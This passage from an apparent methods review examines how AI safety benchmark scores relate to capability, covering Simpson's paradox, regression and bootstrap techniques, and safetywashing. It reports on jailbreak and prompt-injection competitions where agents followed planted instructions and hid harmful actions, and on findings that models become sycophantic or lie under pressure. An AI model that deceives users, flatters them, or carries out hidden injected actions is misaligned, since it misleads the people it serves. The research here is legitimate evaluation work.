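| Original | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| First batch added | 6 | +0.54 | |
| Second batch added | 13 | +0.01 | |
| All | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |

The difference between −0.44 and −0.16 may not reflect any change in the relationship. Both intervals include zero, and the one for all 40 models also includes −0.44. The estimated change is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The 40 models include the original 21, so the larger sample isn't an independent check.

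The mix of developers doesn't account for the change. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger sample, keeping the original number from each developer, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently from older ones, but the data aren't sufficient to establish that.

The researchers also calculated the correlation separately for each of the six developers with at least four models. The table includes a second safety measure, resistance to 50 forbidden requests combined with three published jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals).

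| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are near zero, but most of the individual correlations aren't. Capability could have opposite effects at different companies, or the figures could be mostly noise. If capability and safety were unrelated, four models would still line up perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve, so Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence. None of the twelve correlations would be statistically significant on its own. Even with no relationship at any company, the weighted average would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

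A pooled correlation can be statistically significant even when its direction differs between companies. In the jailbreak column, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was +0.34 across 41 models, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60, but it was negative at three of the six companies.

Differences between developers were clearer. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by safety, removed the part of the rank that capability predicts, and compared what was left across the seven developers with at least three models. The developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in misalignment safety and 67% in jailbreak safety. Sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19%. Correcting for the number of groups lowers the two shares to 34% and 57%. Leaving out one developer at a time gives corrected shares of 27% to 39% for misalignment safety and 41%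 to 69% for jailbreak safety.

Although their capability scores are similar, o3-mini scored 99% on misalignment safety, Grok 4.3 scored 70% and DeepSeek V3 scored 19%. These gaps don't prove that company policy is the cause, because a capability measure based on exam questions can miss differences in how well models work as agents.

### A trade-off among seven models

The tests that Wang and colleagues examined include R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model will carry out as an agent. An early result from the same project looked important. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

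Among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as expected by chance. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the original result was not significant. The correlation for 18 models shifts to between −0.22 and +0.39 when one of the eight developers is left out, depending on which one.

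R-Judge's correlation with capability depends on how the test is scored. The table gives the rank correlation under each scoring method, using the same answers from the same 20 models.

| Scoring rule | What it rewards | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Finding unsafe records with few false alarms | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Being right about both kinds of record | +0.71 | +0.49 |
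| Recall | Finding unsafe records | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records as safe | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Depending on the rule, R-Judge is strongly related to capability or hardly at all. The official score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled every record unsafe would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of

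2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

The contrast between the rules is more stable than the seven-model trade-off was. Whichever developer the researchers left out, F1's correlation with MMLU was at least 0.72 and specificity's was at most 0.32. But specificity's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and fell to 0.16 among 20.

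### Comparing models from the same developer

The simplest remedy is to compare each developer's models only with each other. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) does this for three companies. Its test has 400 messages from invented people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as someone who can't attend a parent's funeral because of a travel ban. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the person could actually follow the advice and how safe it would be to follow (higher is safer). The paper calls the first of these "Capability", but the table calls it feasibility because it doesn't measure general capability.

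| Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model | Change in feasibility | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

In the published scores for all 15 models, feasibility and safety have a correlation of 0.92, and safety rises by 0.47 for each point of feasibility. Within the Gemini family it rises by less than 0.2 per point, and within the Claude family it falls slightly. Four weak open-weight models make the line fitted to all 15 much steeper. Without them, its slope is 0.23 and the correlation is 0.65.

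The slope within a company also depends on which models count as part of a family. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, safety rises by 0.35 per point of feasibility. A line through all four OpenAI models in the test, including the two open-weight ones, rises by 0.45, almost as steeply as the pooled line.

Comparing models from the same developer controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a generally strict refusal policy, but not for changes in post-training from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ in both product line and version, so that pair alone can't show which difference matters.

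Restricting the comparison to one generation helps, but the result may not hold for the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy scores for Google's Pro and Flash models, where a higher score means more sycophancy. Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 to 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 to 1.53). The paper suggests that Google may have changed its training method in between, but could not confirm this. Pro's score fell by 0.48 between generations, about twice the largest gap between Pro and Flash, while Flash's fell by only 0.18.

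Bosnjakovic found a similar improvement over time. Across four generation changes, each within the same company, the newer model showed less of the fault in 26 of 30 comparisons. A line through several generations of one developer's models will therefore partly reflect release date, even if the horizontal axis shows capability. The persuasion study's separate fit avoids this by using models with identical post-training, but outsiders can't give proprietary models identical post-training.

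### Developer terms in a regression

A regression can use every model and still allow for differences between developers. Nakao and Takemoto's regression on size and release date is of this kind, known as a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form it is

violation rate = β₀ + β₁ × log(size) + β₂ × release date + u + noise

The term u is a shift shared by all models of one family. The regression treats these shifts as random draws from a bell curve and estimates their variance, σ²ᵤ. After adjusting for size and date, the ρ in the formula for effective n is σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

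| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| log(size) | −10.5 points | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| Release date | −13.0 points | −17.6 to −8.5 |

These coefficients cover 45 open-weight models from four families and none of the study's 26 proprietary models. They also exclude DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model with a known size, because it was the only one from its family. The study's open-weight models include medical versions of other models in the sample, so some models within a family are more alike than others.

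The estimated variance between families was zero. Nakao and Takemoto take this as a sign that size and recency explain most of the differences between the open-weight families, but they call it only suggestive because there are so few families. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study of this type of regression, found that variance estimates are biased towards zero when there are fewer than five groups. The zero here comes from four families, so it is weak evidence that developers don't matter.

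The zero also affects how the size coefficient should be read. A regression of this kind in effect subtracts a fraction θ of each group's average from its members' values before fitting the line:

θ = 1 − √(σ² / (σ² + m × σ²ᵤ))

If σ²ᵤ is zero, θ is also zero, and the result is an ordinary pooled regression. The table shows results for the nine invented models at different values of σ²ᵤ/σ², with m = 3.

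| σ²ᵤ/σ² | θ | Slope of safety on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| Very large | 1 | −0.60 |

A developer term doesn't always prevent Simpson's paradox. In the example, the slope still has the wrong sign when the two variances are equal. The regression assumes that the developers' shifts are unrelated to the index, but here they are closely related, since developers whose models have higher indices are also safer at any given index.

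Giving each developer its own fixed intercept, instead of a random shift, always yields −0.60 here. This adds one coefficient per developer, and the slope then uses no information from comparisons between companies. *Fixed or random?* found that switching to fixed intercepts gives more conservative tests when the estimated variance is zero or close to it, so this would be a useful check on Nakao and Takemoto's result. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, another simulation study, gives some support to the original method. With fewer than five groups, its slope estimates were still fairly reliable, and the main problem was the estimated variance.

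Nakao and Takemoto also ran a regression on all 12,150 individual answers. An increase of one standard deviation in log(size) multiplied the odds of a violation by about 0.54. This agrees with the main result, but the answers still come from the same four families.

A study can also correct for the wrong kind of dependence. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological research questions, includes a term for whether the model comes from Anthropic and adjusts its standard errors for repeated use of the same prompts. This adjustment accounts for some prompts drawing more refusals than others, but not for the chance that other Anthropic models would behave differently from the ones tested.

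### Leaving out or resampling whole developers

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole developers rather than individual models, gives a more realistic confidence interval for a pooled result. If the sample has eight developers, the researcher draws eight at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the models from each one drawn. Repeating this many times and calculating the correlation each time shows how much it varies with the choice of developers.

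Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety across 19 models from eight developers. After adjusting for capability, it was +0.72. A test that treated the models as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005, which suggests the relationship is nearly certain. However, resampling by developer gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97, so the relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

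Two more models lacked a valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. Also, both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is a simple explanation for the result.

Resampling developers works poorly when there are few of them. Four developers allow only 35 different combinations, and one draw in 64 contains the same developer four times. The resulting intervals are often too narrow.

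Leaving out one developer at a time also can't correct a misleading slope. For the nine invented models, the pooled slope is +0.66 when either A or C is left out and +1.20 when B is left out. It stays positive each time, even though safety falls as capability rises at every developer. Plotting each developer's models in a different colour would show this decline.

### Too few models per developer

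Suppose the safety scores of the nine invented models each carry a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope within developers then has a standard error of about 0.41, and an approximate 95% interval around −0.6 runs from −1.4 to +0.2. Because this interval includes zero, the data would no longer establish that safety falls with capability. With the same errors, the pooled slope is more precise even though it is misleading. Its standard error is 0.18, because it also uses the 80% of the variation in the index that lies between companies.

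Halving the standard error of the within-developer slope would take four times as many models with a similar spread. That could mean 12 models from each of the three companies, but few companies have 12 comparable models from one generation. Testing three models from each of 12 companies would be just as precise and include more independent developers.

That calculation assumes the slope is the same at every company. Wang and colleagues found positive correlations at OpenAI and Anthropic and negative ones at Google, Meta and Mistral. Four to eight models from each company are too few to tell whether those differences are real. If they are, a single average slope describes none of these companies well.

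## Safety scores that rise with general capability

Comparing models from the same developer removes differences between companies, but it doesn't help if the safety test partly measures general ability. A model may score higher on a truthfulness test, for example, because it knows more facts. Every developer's more capable models would then look safer, and safety would appear to improve with size even on a chart that used the models' true sizes.

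When safety scores rise with general capability, the result can be what Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing", presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Their 2024 study measured how closely scores on dozens of safety benchmarks follow general capability, and later studies have used its method.

### How the study measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and, separately, 26 chat models, which had been through post-training. All were open-weight, with sizes from 0.5 billion parameters (a Qwen model) to 180 billion (a Falcon model).

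The researchers first collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, ran a principal component analysis, and used the first component as each model's capability score. This component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

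They then oriented each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the capability scores. They also calculated its rank correlation with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute was known or estimated.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, they looked at how well the capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Among chat models, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675, so a safety benchmark with a 0.7 correlation to general capability is about as close to it as one capability benchmark is to another. They call any correlation below 0.4 low.

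| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
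| Chatbot Arena | Votes for the better answer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
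| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Some of these are not obviously safety tests. The list includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It includes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because people often use "alignment" to mean giving users the answers they prefer.

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. The correlations with compute are similar because the capability score follows compute very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.965 among the base models. Capability probably follows compute less closely among today's proprietary models.

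A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation matters less if scores hardly differ between models, because a developer then has little improvement to advertise.

A safety score can correlate strongly with capability because of the test's content, its scoring rule, safety training that happened to accompany capability, or a real effect of capability on behaviour. Only the last of these could be a scaling effect.

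### Tests that reward knowledge or reasoning

Some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. The other questions can be answered from the text, so they mostly test reading comprehension, and the benchmark's designers included them for comparison. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, compared with 0.77 for the others. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the reading comprehension questions as evidence of safety.

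Calibration is a less obvious case. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p × (1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part measures calibration. The second depends on accuracy and shrinks as a model gets closer to always being right.

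Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence. Its score is (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, which is better even though the model is overconfident. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy among chat models, while a measure based only on the first term, which measures calibration, had a correlation of 0.20.

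Honesty and accuracy can also diverge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, so a model can count as honest even if it is wrong. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Scores on a truthfulness test that mixed the two could therefore rise with scale even as models became more willing to lie.

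The −0.60 warrants some caution because some of the compute figures for proprietary models must be estimates. A weak model may also look honest because it has few settled beliefs to contradict.

### Failures that count as safety

Some tests have the opposite bias and favour weak models. If a test measures how much harm a model completes, a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Suppose a model attempts a share w of harmful tasks and completes a share q of those it attempts. Its safety score is then

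S = 1 − w × q

| Model | Willingness w | Skill q | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Strong, with more safety training | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The strong model with more safety training attempts harm half as often as the weak one, but its safety score is lower. This bias produces a negative correlation between safety score and capability, or hides a positive one.

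AgentHarm works this way, and its main score doesn't count refusals separately. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused often or failed at the tasks. In the published scores for all 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is only about 0.1, so this bias either is small or offsets a real improvement in stronger models.

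Unusable output causes a similar problem. InjecAgent tests whether agents resist instructions planted by an outsider in the material they read. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer on only 116 of 300 items and resisted on 37 of those, or 32%. If the 184 unusable answers counted as safe, its score would be (37 + 184)/300 ≈ 74%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scoring only usable answers, although this means that different models are scored on different items.

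The same effect can appear within a single model. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a "Complexity Paradox", in which agents seem safer on complicated tasks because they fail at the planning and the test counts that failure as a refusal.

One remedy is to give the model harmless tasks of equal difficulty and divide its completion rate on the harmful tasks by its rate on the harmless ones. In the invented example, the weak model completes 10% of the harmful tasks and would complete 20% of the harmless ones, which gives 0.10/0.20 = 0.50, its true willingness. The same calculation gives 0.50 and 0.25 for the strong models. Lumen-bench's 110 legitimate tasks allow a rough version of this check. PropensityBench instead counts any use of the forbidden tool, whether or not it would achieve anything.

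### More safety training for more capable models

Safety scores can also correlate with capability because the more capable models are newer and had more safety training (the P term in the slope formula).

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier system's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to do the same for the later one. Several companies had meanwhile added new kinds of safety training and separate programs that monitor conversations. A monitoring program can make a product safer without any change to the model. If the later system also scored higher on general benchmarks, the improvement would still look like a benefit of capability on a chart of safety against capability.

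Base models provide a check because they haven't had any post-training. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.70 for base models and 0.81 for chat models. MT-Bench's correlations were 0.64 and 0.79. Most of the relationship therefore exists before safety training, which suggests that these two tests mainly measure capability. The check is only partial, since newer base models may also have seen more of the test questions in their training text.

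### Capability that changes behaviour

A model that misreads an instruction might delete the wrong folder, and a model that reads better will make that mistake less often. This improves safety, but it is a scaling effect only if the model reads better because of greater scale rather than a longer reasoning budget or better training data.

Tests of instruction-following fit this explanation, at least for easy cases. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between capability and following precise instructions, such as a word limit. On a test of keeping to simple rules, the correlation was 0.42 for straightforward scenarios but only 0.16 when the user tried to get the model to break the rule. Capability seems to help a model understand a rule more than it helps it resist such attempts. However, the chat models also differ in post-training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of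 capability.

The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer, because larger models made more accurate claims even when all of them had the same additional training. Accuracy is also a kind of knowledge, so this result could equally belong with the tests that reward knowledge. Whether it counts as a safety result depends on the harm in question. Someone who acts on false medical advice is harmed whether the model was ignorant or dishonest, so a more knowledgeable model is safer for them. But better factual knowledge doesn't show that a model is less likely to deceive deliberately.

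Capability can also make behaviour worse. The sycophancy correlation was −0.67 among chat models and −0.66 among base models. Post-training can't be the cause in base models, which haven't had any. A likely explanation is that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at predicting the answer a particular user wants. Developers can counteract this. *The Granularity Gap* found that newer Gemini models were less sycophantic than older ones, so the trend among base models doesn't predict how today's products behave.

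### Partial correlation

The usual way to check whether size matters beyond capability is a partial correlation. It measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. For safety S and size N, with the capability index C held constant, the formula is

r(S,N | C) = (r(S,N) − r(S,C) × r(N,C)) / √((1 − r(S,C)²) × (1 − r(N,C)²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.70 between safety and size, 0.80 between safety and the index, and 0.85 between size and the index. Then

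r(S,N | C) = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.7225)) = 0.02 / 0.316 ≈ 0.06

The correlation between safety and size almost disappears after controlling for the index. Controlling for size instead leaves a correlation of (0.80 − 0.70 × 0.85)/0.376 ≈ 0.54 between safety and the index.

Despite this result, size could still affect safety through capability, if larger models are more capable and more capable models behave better. In that case, an increase of one standard deviation in size raises the index by 0.85 standard deviations, which raises safety by 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 standard deviations. Nearly all of the 0.70 would then be an effect of size. Holding the index constant removes this effect because it compares larger and smaller models that are equally capable.

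The same three correlations can also arise if size has no effect on safety. Suppose a developer's resources determine all three quantities, and resources have a correlation of 0.86 with size, 0.99 with the index and 0.81 with safety. The correlation between size and safety is then 0.86 × 0.81 ≈ 0.70, and the other two correlations are also the same as before. Training a larger model with the same recipe would improve safety in the first case but not in the second, yet the partial correlation is 0.06 in both. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to know how the models were trained, or to train a larger model with the same recipe and measure its safety.

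The result is also very sensitive to the correlations that go into it.

| Correlation of safety and size | Partial correlation with the index held constant |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 0.65 | −0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 |

With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.06 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.40 to 0.50. The problem is worse when size and the index are very strongly correlated. In the base-model panel of Ren and colleagues, the capability score has a correlation of 0.965 with compute. Only about 7% of the variation in one is therefore independent of the other, which is too little for a reliable comparison.

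Holding the index constant can also introduce a bias. Among models with equal scores, the larger ones are often older. Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-8B have similar ECIs, for instance, but the smaller model is a year newer. If safety training improved over that year, larger models will look less safe at a given level of capability, even if size itself doesn't make them less safe.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) controlled for general ability differently. It tested 10 frontier models in 10 languages and compared safety results with accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU across the 100 combinations of model and language. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks and 0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity. It then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so that the correlations measured only whether a model is safer in the languages it handles unusually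 well. They shrank to −0.03 and 0.23.

General language ability therefore doesn't explain much of why a model is safer in one language than another. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish, although average accuracy on the knowledge test was only 1.5 points lower in Spanish. But the subtraction also removes most of the differences in capability between models, so the change from −0.47 to −0.03 can't show whether a more capable model would be safer overall.

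### Do the correlations belong to the test or to the models?

A more basic objection to the whole method is that the correlations describe a particular group of existing models. They reflect how developers happened to train those models and may not be a property of the test. Anyone could also get a low correlation by choosing a suitable group of models.

A hypothetical example with four models shows how much this can matter. The models take a test of hazardous knowledge on which a higher score means that the model knows less. Developers then remove the hazardous knowledge from the two most capable models.

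| Model, from least to most capable | Original safety score | After removing the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 75 |
| D | 40 | 80 |

The rank correlation with capability goes from −1 to +0.8 without any change to the test. *Safetywashing* would reclassify the benchmark from one where scores get worse with capability to one that is prone to safetywashing, although in this case real safety work would have caused the higher scores.

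Something similar happens in the study's own data for a version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers and a judge rates whether they are truthful. The scores' correlation with capability was 0.75 among base models but only 0.33 among chat models. An evasive answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and post-training can teach even a weak model to give one. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was higher among chat models (0.73) than among base models (0.50).

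The correlations between safety scores and general capability are useful even if they aren't permanent. A researcher deciding what to work on wants to know which problems will probably go away as models improve, and correlations across current models give a reasonable first guess as long as developers keep training models in much the same way. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations whenever training methods change. They also calculated them separately for base and chat models, which limits the influence of post-training. Comparing models from a single family would limit it further.

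This reply is adequate for setting research priorities, but anyone who gives it has accepted the point about causes. A correlation of 0.8 is a good reason to doubt that a higher score reflects safety work. Finding out whether the test really measures capability requires examining its questions and scoring, as with BBQ and the Brier score.

Ren and colleagues argue that when greater capability really does reduce a safety problem, safety researchers should leave it to ordinary progress and concentrate on problems that scale won't solve. That makes sense for allocating effort, but a hospital or a regulator still needs to know how often a model makes dangerous mistakes, whatever the reason. More capable models are also not necessarily safer overall, since the models that avoided more misconceptions also had more hazardous knowledge.

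### Resistance to attack

Resistance to deliberate attacks is the clearest case where safety doesn't simply follow capability. The AI Security Institute compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, across a range of malicious requests. The R² was 0.097, so in a linear fit, GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in resistance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative, which *Safetywashing* would class as low.

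The Institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. Its other tests support this. Simple, widely available attacks broke some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. Protections within the same system were also usually stronger against biological misuse than against other misuse. General capability can't explain that difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

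However, an R² of 0.097 does not rule out a moderately strong relationship. For 20 independent models, an interval around a correlation of 0.31 would run from about −0.15 to 0.66. GPQA is also a single science test, and a broader index might give a different result.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from another public competition, finding that model family and training method mattered more than raw capability. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to get agents based on 13 models to follow planted instructions. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

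An attack in that competition counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and met a condition for concealing it. A weak agent that fell for the attack but failed at either one would have counted as robust. This scoring rule could hide some benefit of capability to robustness, although it can't easily explain large differences in robustness between models that are all competent agents.

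### A general alignment factor

Broader tests of behaviour can give a very different result. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as sycophancy, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Many scenarios ran for several turns, and a simulated user pushed harder if the model began to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5 (higher is safer). On 50 scenarios that people also graded, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score.

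Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, and the first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in tests of human intelligence. Only self-preservation had a negative weight, which was close to zero (−0.11).

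They also asked whether this factor just measures capability. For the 19 models with an ECI score, the correlation between the two was 0.72, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in the alignment factor (0.72² ≈ 0.52). With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer tend to score alike.

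The factor therefore tracks capability to a considerable extent, but the correlation doesn't show why. The sample includes models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and models from late 2025, so much of the correlation could arise because newer models had more safety training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may exist because developers train for many kinds of good behaviour at once. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works on protecting privacy and preventing manipulation, so the scores would rise together even if the behaviours had no common source.

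Models of similar capability also behaved quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all have ECIs of roughly 142 to 146 at their higher reasoning settings, but their average alignment scores were 4.66, 4.28 and 3.66. The one-point gap between the first and last is more than half the range across all 24 models (2.92 to 4.66). The judge was a Claude model, although a separate check found negligible bias towards other Claude models.

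Comparisons between models from the same developer give mixed results. The four Qwen3 models have their sizes in their names, and their scores rose from 3.31 at 14 billion parameters to 3.32 at 32 billion, 3.45 at 80 billion and 3.77 at 235 billion. Among Mistral's three models, the one called Large had the lowest score (2.92), behind Small (3.05) and Medium (3.16).

The benchmark's results on attacks are closer to those of the AI Security Institute. Resistance to adversarial inputs was the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the three with the best overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.88 on handling harmful requests and related risks but 4.03 on resisting attacks. The correlation could therefore be 0.72 for average behaviour but much weaker for attack resistance, and an overall safety score alone would not show the difference.
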